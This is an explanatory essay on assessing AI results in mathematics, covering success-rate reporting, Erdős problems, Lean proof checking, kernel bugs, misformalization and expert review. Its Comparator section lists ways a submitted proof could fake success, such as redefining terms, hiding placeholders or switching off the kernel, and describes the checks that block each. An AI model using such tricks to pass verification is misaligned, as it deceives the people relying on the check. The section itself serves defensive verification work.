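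Comparing this with Aletheia's 0.6% doesn't show that AI became four times better at Erdős problems between December and May, because the agents, models, budgets and problems were all different. Somebody has to write a problem in Lean before it can enter the collection, which is much easier for a clear yes-or-no question than for one that asks for "good bounds" or a description of all cases. The 353 problems are therefore probably weighted towards questions that have a definite answer for a prover to find.

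The figure of "a few hundred dollars per problem" is the cost of a successful proof, and leaves out what the team spent on the 344 problems that its agent did not solve. If every attempt had cost $300, the whole search would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved. The true figure could be higher, since an agent that fails may keep going until its budget runs out. In a later test on 68 problems chosen in advance, Adamczewski included the failures and found a cost of roughly $10,000 per solution.

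An average cost that counts only successful attempts can leave out the worst results. *h1* (2026), which presents another Lean-proving system, uses the DeepMind team's convention for six Erdős problems. All 16 attempts at one of them, Problem 125, ended in software timeouts. Those attempts cost money, but the average cost of solving the problem is undefined because none succeeded. The paper also gives success rates that include every attempt and count errors as failures.

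A claimed success can also mislead if the number of attempts is left out. Researchers often report "pass@k", the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A system that solves a certain problem on 3% of its attempts has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred, though its ability is the same in each case. A reader who sees only "solved" can't tell whether the system is likely to succeed on its next attempt or would probably need dozens.

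### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

OpenAI's October 2026 release was far larger. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received most of its roughly 4,000 problems in a single prompt each. Solutions or progress on 372 of them is a rate of 9.3%, but that figure includes partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems tried.

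OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company published statistics on attempted problems along with the results. The model made no reported progress on about 91% of the 4,000 problems. The commentator and cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) was therefore wrong to object the next day, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, that "we know nothing about the failure rate". He has a better case about the method, which OpenAI described only vaguely. A single total also cannot show which kinds of problem the model failed on, which a user would want to know before giving it a new one.

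The rate also depends heavily on who chose the 4,000 and how. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had a success rate of 45%. The rates probably differ because the problems were different, not because the company's models had become five times worse. A reader who saw only one rate would have been badly misled about the other set.

OpenAI estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. Like the DeepMind figure, this average includes only successes. If the failed problems took as long as the successful ones, the model used about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress.

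Quanta Magazine reports 377 results rather than 372 and doesn't explain the difference. According to TechSpot, 372 is the number of groups into which OpenAI sorted its results. The extra five may be due to groups that hold more than one result. Quanta mentions, for example, that the release included two different proofs of the same theorem about prime numbers. Either total gives a rate of about 9%.

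The reported share of results with Lean code varies too. Leech and colleagues put it at 42% four days after the release, and the Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, put it at about 45% of the papers in November (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, so the share may have grown between the two counts. On either figure, more than half of the release had no complete machine-checked proof and depended on human readers to find mistakes.

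Readers quickly found some of the failures. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of one sign error. The error invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for mathematics at this level.

One error led to three withdrawals, which shows that the manuscripts are not independent of each other. The proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions (Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals) relies on two other new manuscripts from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate it too. Losses are therefore likely to come in clusters, and a low number of withdrawals in the first week is weak evidence of how many of the 372 results will survive.

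### Why problems on one list differ so much

Even a complete list of the problems attempted doesn't show how hard they were. Some of Erdős's questions came out of years of work, and some were passing thoughts that he may never have tried to answer. His prizes ranged from $10 to several thousand dollars. Bloom's site lists each problem on one line, whether specialists have worked on it for decades or nobody has spent an afternoon on it.

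AI systems naturally solve neglected problems first. Feng and colleagues attribute the open status of the problems Aletheia resolved to "obscurity rather than difficulty", and think the right expert could easily have settled any of them, with the possible exception of Problem 1051. Liu reports that mathematicians generally regard the solutions of early 2026 as low-hanging fruit. A raw count of solutions therefore mostly measures how many easy problems were on the list. If a list has 50 neglected problems and five famous ones, a system that solves the 50 looks ten times better than one that solves the five.

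The count can also understate a system's ability, because the remaining problems get harder as the easy ones are solved. A better system could have a lower success rate on the problems still open in 2027 than a weaker one had on those open in 2025. Bloom expected this from the start, and hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure questions and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

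Telling a neglected problem from a hard one requires estimating how much people had already worked on it. No database records this, but there are several clues.

Papers that attack the problem are direct evidence of effort. Earlier work on questions closely related to Problem 1051 did not settle it, which is one reason to rate it above the other three. By contrast, nearly half of the conjectures in *OEIS Open* concern sequences whose entries list no links or references, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. Citations of the paper that posed the problem are much weaker evidence, because most people who cite a long list of problems are interested in only one of them. Famous problems have also received more work than the published record shows, since mathematicians rarely write up failed attempts.

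Partial results are probably the best clue that capable people have tried to solve a problem. If several people have proved special cases or improved a bound step by step, one can see where they got stuck and whether a new solution gets further. A problem with no partial results may be too hard for anyone to make a start, or it may be so obscure that nobody has tried, and only a specialist is likely to know which.

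A prize shows how hard or important someone thought a problem was. Erdős set his amounts before he knew how the problems would turn out, so a wish to make an AI result look good or bad can't have influenced them. But they are one man's guesses, often many decades old, and he could overestimate a problem as easily as underestimate it.

A problem's age is the clue to its difficulty that announcements cite most often, but it is the least informative. A thousand people may have tried a problem that has been "open for 56 years", or nobody may have read it since it appeared. The age is impressive only if there is also evidence that people were trying to solve the problem.

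### How fast people were solving them before

Before crediting AI with many solutions, one should ask how many problems would have been solved anyway. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025. That is between five and six a month, before the models could do much. Some of these changes, like some of the AI results, only recorded that somebody had found or checked an older proof.

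Totals published at different times give an estimate of the later pace. The site had 483 solved problems when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2026, 565 in August, and 576 on 17 October. That is about 12 a month up to August, roughly double the earlier pace, and then between five and six a month again. The comparison is rough because Bloom added about 40 problems to the list over the same period, and any that already had solutions would raise the total without a new solution.

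These figures surely don't mean that AI doubled the rate for half a year and then stopped helping, just as the models were producing their most impressive results. There are several better explanations. Literature searches accounted for many of the changes in early 2026, and the number of lost solutions they can find is limited. The easy problems were running out. The site may not yet reflect OpenAI's October manuscripts. Bloom also describes a growing number of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read, and the site doesn't mark a problem as solved until somebody has checked the paper.

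The rate at which people solve problems without AI has also changed. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta that he has stopped trying because there is no point now that AI can solve them. He or others would eventually have solved some of the problems that AI systems settle today. AI has therefore increased the total number of solved problems by less than the number it has solved, but nobody knows how much less.

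### The well-known problems

Up to early 2026, AI systems mostly solved open problems that nobody had bothered with. But by the count of Leech and colleagues, the October release has apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, and at least three are of the highest theoretical interest. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so the model did not get there mainly by searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

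The clearest case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long known that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie in a vertical strip of width 1. Under the full hypothesis, they all lie on the strip's centre line. Before October 2026, nobody could rule out zeros anywhere in the strip except in slivers at its edges that become ever thinner along its length. In a 199-page manuscript, OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is empty.

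One consequence is that the standard estimate for the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10^16, this bound is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full Riemann hypothesis. The result was far weaker than the full hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved six weeks later, but far stronger than anything known before. The number theorist Frank Calegari described it as an intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without the full hypothesis. Outsiders have rechecked the Lean version of the proof.

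Generations of number theorists had worked on the zeros, so neglect can't explain this. The region they managed to clear of zeros is extremely thin, which shows how hard they found the work. The proof's originality is a separate question. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes by elimination, but that the manuscript presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

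Critics are right that none of these results has a practical use for now, but practical use has little to do with difficulty. Another of the results is a method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing. The method's running time grows very slightly more slowly than that of the standard one. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to deploy it soon, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, including some practical ones.

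One verified result like the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is enough to show that an AI system can sometimes solve a problem on which many experts have failed, and 3,600 failures on other problems do not weaken that claim. The failures do matter for estimating how often this will happen. The quasi-Riemann result helps little with that estimate, because OpenAI says that it did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed much more than three hours of computing. Nobody has tested a system that proves theorems this famous with a 9% success rate and a three-hour average.

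## What a machine-checked proof establishes

A success rate means little unless someone has checked the successes, and checking is easiest when the result is an object that people can test for themselves. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge announced in July 2026 fits in one social media post, and a patient student can verify it with pen and paper.

### A counterexample anyone can check

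The conjecture goes back to a 1939 paper by Ott-Heinrich Keller. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a point (x, y, z) to another point using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant, computed from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, because neighbouring points land in different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map reverses the original everywhere.

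Alpöge's map takes (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample requires showing that the determinant is constant and that the map isn't reversible. One finds the determinant by computing nine derivatives, combining them and expanding the result, where every term cancels except −2. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* fairly describes this as tedious but simple calculus.

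The other half is arithmetic. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. This point therefore also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does (−1, 3/2, 13/2). A reverse map would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to three different points, which no function can do.

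That disproves the conjecture in three dimensions, and adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged disproves it in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* explains why such a short formula was so hard to find. Polynomial maps with a constant determinant are easy to write down, and so are ones that send different points to the same place, but nobody had found a map with both properties.

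Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed all this within days in Isabelle, another proof checker. They also covered versions of the conjecture that require the determinant to be exactly 1. Multiplying the first coordinate by −1/2 changes the determinant from −2 to 1, and the map still sends the three points to the same point. Readers can accept the result without trusting Anthropic or knowing how Claude found the map.

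### How Lean checks a proof

As Adamczewski points out, solving most open problems requires proving a general statement rather than finding a particular object, and no calculation can go through infinitely many cases. Somebody has to read the proof, or a computer has to check it.

Until recently, checking a proof by computer took too much work for most new results. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its AI had written the proof's 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

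A theorem in Lean consists of a **statement** and a proof. The statement relies on **definitions**, such as that of a prime number, which rely on simpler definitions. Most of these definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that experts have checked carefully. According to Hales, Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems.

Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof as an item of that type. A type is a kind of data, such as a number or a name, and a program that takes a number will not accept a name. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for all whole numbers is a function that turns any whole number n into a proof for n. The complete proof is one large expression built from such functions, called the **proof term**. The **kernel** checks that every function in the proof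 term receives and returns the right type, and that the type of the whole expression is the theorem's statement.

People and AI systems almost always write short commands, such as one that does routine algebra, and other parts of Lean turn these into a proof term. Those parts are large and have bugs, but a bug there usually does no harm, because the kernel rejects the faulty term.

Every proof also rests on **axioms**, which Lean accepts without proof. The three standard axioms let users treat two statements that imply each other as equal, treat equivalent objects as one object, and choose an item from any collection that is not empty. Mathematicians use these principles routinely. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, which helps find gaps. If a writer skips a step with the word "sorry", Lean adds an extra axiom to the list.

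### Comparator

A Lean file may compile without errors and still not prove what its author claims, because it can run programs during compilation that interfere with the check. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, therefore recommends stricter checks for proofs that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. However, Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

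The recommended tool is Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean. The person checking the proof supplies a trusted file containing the statement without a proof, and the AI system supplies a file containing the same statement with a proof. Comparator compiles both in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer. It then runs four checks, each of which blocks a different kind of false success.

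The statement the model proved must be identical to the statement it was given. Otherwise a model asked to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, could return a theorem named "goldbach" that covers only the even numbers up to a million.

Every definition behind the statement must also be unchanged. A submission could copy Goldbach's conjecture exactly but redefine "prime" to mean any positive integer. Then 4 = 1 + 3, 6 = 1 + 5, and so on, so the conjecture is trivial.

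The proof may use only the axioms on an approved list, normally the standard three. This stops a submission from declaring the conjecture as an axiom or hiding a "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, in one of its lemmas. It also excludes a popular shortcut in which a compiled program does a calculation in place of the kernel. Adamczewski warns that submitters can subvert this shortcut.

Finally, Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again, because parts of it may have bypassed the kernel the first time. Lean has a debugging option that switches the kernel off, and a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it.

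According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, these guarantees hold only if the trusted file is trustworthy, the sandbox and the kernel work, and the user has not compiled the submission beforehand, because its code could then have altered the trusted file.

When a problem requires an answer as well as a proof, a person or another program must check the answer separately. For example, the trusted file might leave a blank for "true" or "false" and require a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills the blank. A submission can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof then takes one line, because the two sides are the same, and Comparator accepts it.

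### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The proof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and the file had no "sorry" in it. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what happened. The kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and the proof hid an invalid expression there. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False". In logic everything follows from a falsehood, so a kernel with this bug could have accepted a proof of any statement at all. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after the report.

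Nanoda, a separately written kernel, had also accepted the proof, but because of a different bug. Its developers had already fixed that bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson compares independent checkers to a spare car that you tow behind you and that breaks down when the first one does. He knew of no case where such a checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. The nanoda episode is only a weak argument against using several checkers, though it is a good reason to keep them up to date.

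By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has been proved unable to accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, which makes the check slightly circular. The software that runs con-leche could also have bugs, so Breitner had AI translate the kernel into a different programming language, as con-ron. A false theorem would have to get past all of these programs, so once they have all accepted a proof, a kernel error is unlikely, and an error in the theorem's statement is far more likely.

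### Misformalization

Lean's whole numbers start at zero, and subtraction on them stops there: 3 − 5 is 0, because −2 is not a whole number of this type. This convention can turn a famous open problem into an exercise. Take the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. One could express it by saying that for every N there are two different primes p and q above N with (p − q)² ≤ 4. An unwary translator might write this in Lean as:

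```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧
  p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4
```

The twin prime conjecture says that for every N, there are two different primes p and q above N with (p − q)² ≤ 4. If p and q are natural numbers in Lean, the same formula is much easier to prove, because Lean computes p − q as 0 whenever p is smaller than q. For N = 100, the primes p = 101 and q = 997 satisfy it. Any two different primes above N work if p is the smaller one, so the Lean statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Comparator would accept this proof because it checks proofs against the statement in the trusted file, and that statement contains the mistake.

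A misformalization can also make a true statement false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. An AI system that may either prove or disprove a conjecture can exploit errors that make the formal statement easier to prove or easier to disprove.

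An expert would spot these two mistakes quickly. But in modern mathematics, the definitions can be longer than most proofs. Buzzard mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another million-dollar problem, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code define the theorem's terms, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those lines carefully.

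He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved it. This makes sense for a known theorem, because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the classification false, and then no proof would exist. A proof is much less reassuring for an open problem, because nobody knows whether the correct statement is true, and the system may have succeeded only because of a mistake in the statement it proved.

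The best protection is for someone who knows the problem well to read the Lean statement before any system tries to prove it. Bloom did this for every machine-translated statement in Epoch AI's test on Erdős problems. It also helps to prove a few easy consequences of the definitions, such as that 7 counts as prime and 1 does not.

### When the original question is the trouble

Even a perfect translation into Lean can miss the intended question if the original wording is faulty or vague.

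Erdős Problem 124 is about writing numbers as sums of powers. It starts with some bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1 (here 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). All the powers of these bases go into a pool, including a 1 for each base: 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. The problem is whether every large enough number is a sum of items from the pool, with each item used at most once.

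In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved in Lean that every positive integer is a sum of powers of the given bases, with each power of each base used at most once. The proof is short. For each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The problem assumes that the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, so across all the bases, the powers smaller than x add up to at least x − 1. If the powers before x already give every number up to their total, adding x extends the range without leaving a gap. Repeating this step from 1 upward gives every positive integer.

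But in a 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question that excludes the 1s. Without them, the pool starts with gaps and the argument fails at its first step. They also required that the bases have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor. Erdős left these conditions out when he repeated the question elsewhere, and the Lean statement followed the easier version. Aristotle correctly proved that version, which Erdős had published, but the harder one stayed open.

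Erdős's wording of Problem 75, on infinite graphs, is flawed, so a proof of the statement as written does not settle what he wanted to know. Comparing the Lean code with his wording would not reveal the flaw, because the two agree. The person checking the claim has to know enough about the subject to work out what Erdős must have meant.

**Problem 741** concerns sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density. The question is whether every such set can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The density of a set is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it, but for some sets this share never settles on one value. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up 11% of the numbers up to 999 and 56% of those up to 1,999, and the share keeps swinging between these values. This set has no density in the strict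 sense, but it has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9.

A Lean statement has to use one of these meanings, and the answer depends on which one it uses. According to Adamczewski, DeepMind's agent proved that one can always split the set if "density" means upper density, and disproved this for strict density. The question is still open for lower density. Bloom's site now lists the problem as solved, which seems reasonable, though a reader who sees only "solved" might not guess that the answer is yes for one meaning and no for another.

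This affects the counts in the previous section. The nine successes of DeepMind's agent were nine Lean statements from only seven Erdős problems. Adamczewski considers four of the seven unambiguously resolved. The other three are Problems 741, 12 and 138. Problems 12 and 138 remain open, because the agent settled only two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138.

### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

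Lean code attached to a paper does not always prove the paper's main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with code, the Lean files do not even state the main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing the formal proofs.

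A machine-checked proof may use a different argument from the written proof, even if both prove the same theorem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. It also proves that no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text into a formal language, though people can still check a particular translation.

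If the Lean statement correctly expresses the Navier–Stokes theorem and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true regardless of the mismatch with the paper. But a mathematician who wants to use a step from the paper in her own work can't assume that Lean checked that step.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoided this problem because it came with no written argument. Alpöge says he had the result on Monday 16 November 2026. That Friday he posted a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean. According to Quanta Magazine, his attempts to get a readable version from Claude had produced over 250,000 pages, which he decided not to share.

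Checkers therefore had only the code, and the most important question was whether its main theorem was the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so checkers did not have to rely on Alpöge or Claude for it.

In Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, every complex zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function is undefined. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value at s = 1, and the exclusion prevents that value from affecting the statement.

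*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks made on the day of the announcement. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, first compiled all 175,187 files. He then exported the proof as plain data, with no code that could interfere with a checker, and ran several kernels on it. The export is 61 gigabytes, but con-leche checked its nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes. It also confirmed that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement.

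The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not handle one construction in the proof, so they gave no verdict. The kernel lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them only after Sutherland raised the limit. Neither problem indicates an error in the proof. The official Comparator run had not finished at 22:05 UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Check | Result | Source |
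|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nov, 16:43 | Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors | Sutherland |
| 20 Nov, about 18:17 | Replaying every file through Lean's kernel | Accepted | Sutherland |
| 20 Nov, 19:05 | nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted after 28 minutes | Sutherland |
| 20 Nov, 21:19 | con-leche on the exported proof, and comparison of the statements | Accepted; statements identical | Sutherland |
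| 20 Nov, about 21:55 | lean4lean on every file | Accepted | Sutherland |

At 13:55 the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. By then Comparator had also confirmed the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. These further checks matter because Sutherland ran his with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it would have been awkward to rely on one company's AI for both the proof and the check. The communities based their verdict on four questions that Buzzard had published on 12 November: whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in Lean.

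*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a traditional proof that appeared on the same day as the Lean proof. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. The Lean proof was far longer, but mathematicians could be sure of it within about a day.

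### Novelty, authorship, difficulty and understanding

The kernel does not check whether a theorem is new, but a formal proof can help with a search for earlier work because it contains every lemma the argument uses. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a guide to the proof that includes a census of the published results behind the Lean code.

A proof term does not record who thought of what. A model working alone could produce the same term as a mathematician who dictated every step. People know about Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof from his own account, not from the code.

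The length of a proof doesn't reliably show how difficult the problem was either. The Jacobian counterexample fits in three lines, yet mathematicians had failed to find it for 87 years. The Riemann proof had 17 million lines on 20 November. Five days later, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems, and all six kernels accepted it. The length of a Lean proof also depends on how much of the background is already in Mathlib, since the writer has to supply whatever is missing.

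Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. A few days after the announcement, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had independently checked the Lean code by 21 November. A day later, the guide he is writing with the help of three AI systems had reached 265 pages. It explains how the Riemann hypothesis follows from thirteen other statements in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet fully prove any of them.

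## What expert readers find that other checks miss

Lean can accept a proof that nobody has read. A specialist who reads it can judge whether the problem mattered and where the ideas came from, and may notice that the written proof differs from the one Lean checked.

That last kind of mismatch is easy to create by accident. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, was translated into Lean by GPT-5.6 Sol at its author's request, which took eight days. The translation exposed gaps in two cases that several AI reviews had missed, and the model repaired them. Two days after it finished, a comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean still relied on assumptions the paper did not make. Lean did not flag these assumptions, because a theorem with extra assumptions can still be correctly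 proved. Further work removed them.

### The unit distance conjecture

The May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture had unusually good readers. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12, as Devlin explains in *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*. For large numbers of points, a finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 apart, points separated by three steps across and four steps up are also exactly one unit apart, because 3² + 4² = 5².

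Erdős used grids like this to get about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs from n points, where c is a positive constant. As n grows, c/log log n shrinks towards zero, so the exponent approaches 1. Erdős conjectured that the exponent approaches 1 for every arrangement. The best proven upper limit is about n^(4/3).

OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs. The exponent therefore does not tend to 1 as n grows. Its best possible value is still unknown.

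The proof treats each point of the plane as a complex number, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. Erdős's grid comes from the simplest suitable number system, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers. The model used a sequence of ever larger number systems. Each forms a grid in a space of many dimensions, and the proof projects part of that grid onto the plane. Roughly speaking, a system of size f gives A^f points, each with about B^f partners at distance 1, where A and B are fixed numbers above 1. The number of partners therefore remains a fixed power of the number of points as f increases, whereas within any single system it grows more slowly.

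According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. OpenAI also showed the proof to outside mathematicians. Nine of them published a shorter proof, with their own comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

Expert readers found the model's argument correct but more complicated than necessary. It controlled the behaviour of many primes at once, and Will Sawin noticed after reading it that one prime is enough. The readers also traced where the argument's parts came from. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to build the sequence of number systems it uses, and had already used such sequences to make codes and sphere packings. The literature contained a stronger version than the model needed. One new idea was to let the size of the number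 system grow without limit in this problem. Alon and colleagues think most experts believed the conjecture, which may help explain why nobody had fully worked out the idea before.

Their simplified proof gives an explicit ε of about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, so small that n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^ε reached 2. Sawin then raised ε to 0.014, for which n^ε reaches 2 at about 3 × 10²¹ points. Such a large improvement within weeks suggests that people understood how the proof worked and where its bound could be improved.

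Opinions of the result's importance varied. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, one of the nine, called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several experts told OpenAI a proof of the conjecture would have been far richer than a counterexample, because it would probably have required new methods that also work on other problems. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

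Later work is better evidence of a result's value than first reactions are. By August, OpenAI could list five follow-up papers by other people, including a disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. The known tools had turned out to be useful on problems where nobody had tried them.

Bloom, who had often criticised the use of his list to measure AI progress, calls this solution of Problem 90, together with those of Problems 146 and 183, a "watershed moment". He writes in his paper with Adamczewski that many earlier AI solutions settled obscure questions by making small changes to well-known techniques. But these three problems were famous in their fields, and mathematicians had published many papers and partial results on them.

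Problem 146 is about how many links a network can have before it must contain a given pattern. Problem 183 is about joining every pair of points with a coloured line without making a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, this is possible for five points but not for six. The model showed that the largest possible number of points grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. Both solutions were among OpenAI's ten results of August 2026, which Bloom rated above the unit distance result, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

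### Reviewing the ten results

OpenAI's manuscript on the ten results spans nearly 250 pages and fields from geometry to quantum computing, so no single reader could judge it all. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of the manuscript's chapters and reports no confirmed error in any main result.

An earlier version of one review reported an error in a chapter about games in which two players who cannot communicate answer a referee's questions. The chapter proves that when the players play many rounds at once, their chance of winning every round shrinks exponentially. The Sienickis objected that a condition in one lemma was the wrong way round. It seemed to require a high average chance of winning the remaining rounds, but the argument needed a high chance of losing them.

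The Sienickis objected to a lemma that is correct in the manuscript. The manuscript marks a loss with a bar over a letter, and the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. Their objection was valid for the garbled formula, which may even have a counterexample. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page, but anyone who repeats it will be spreading an error.

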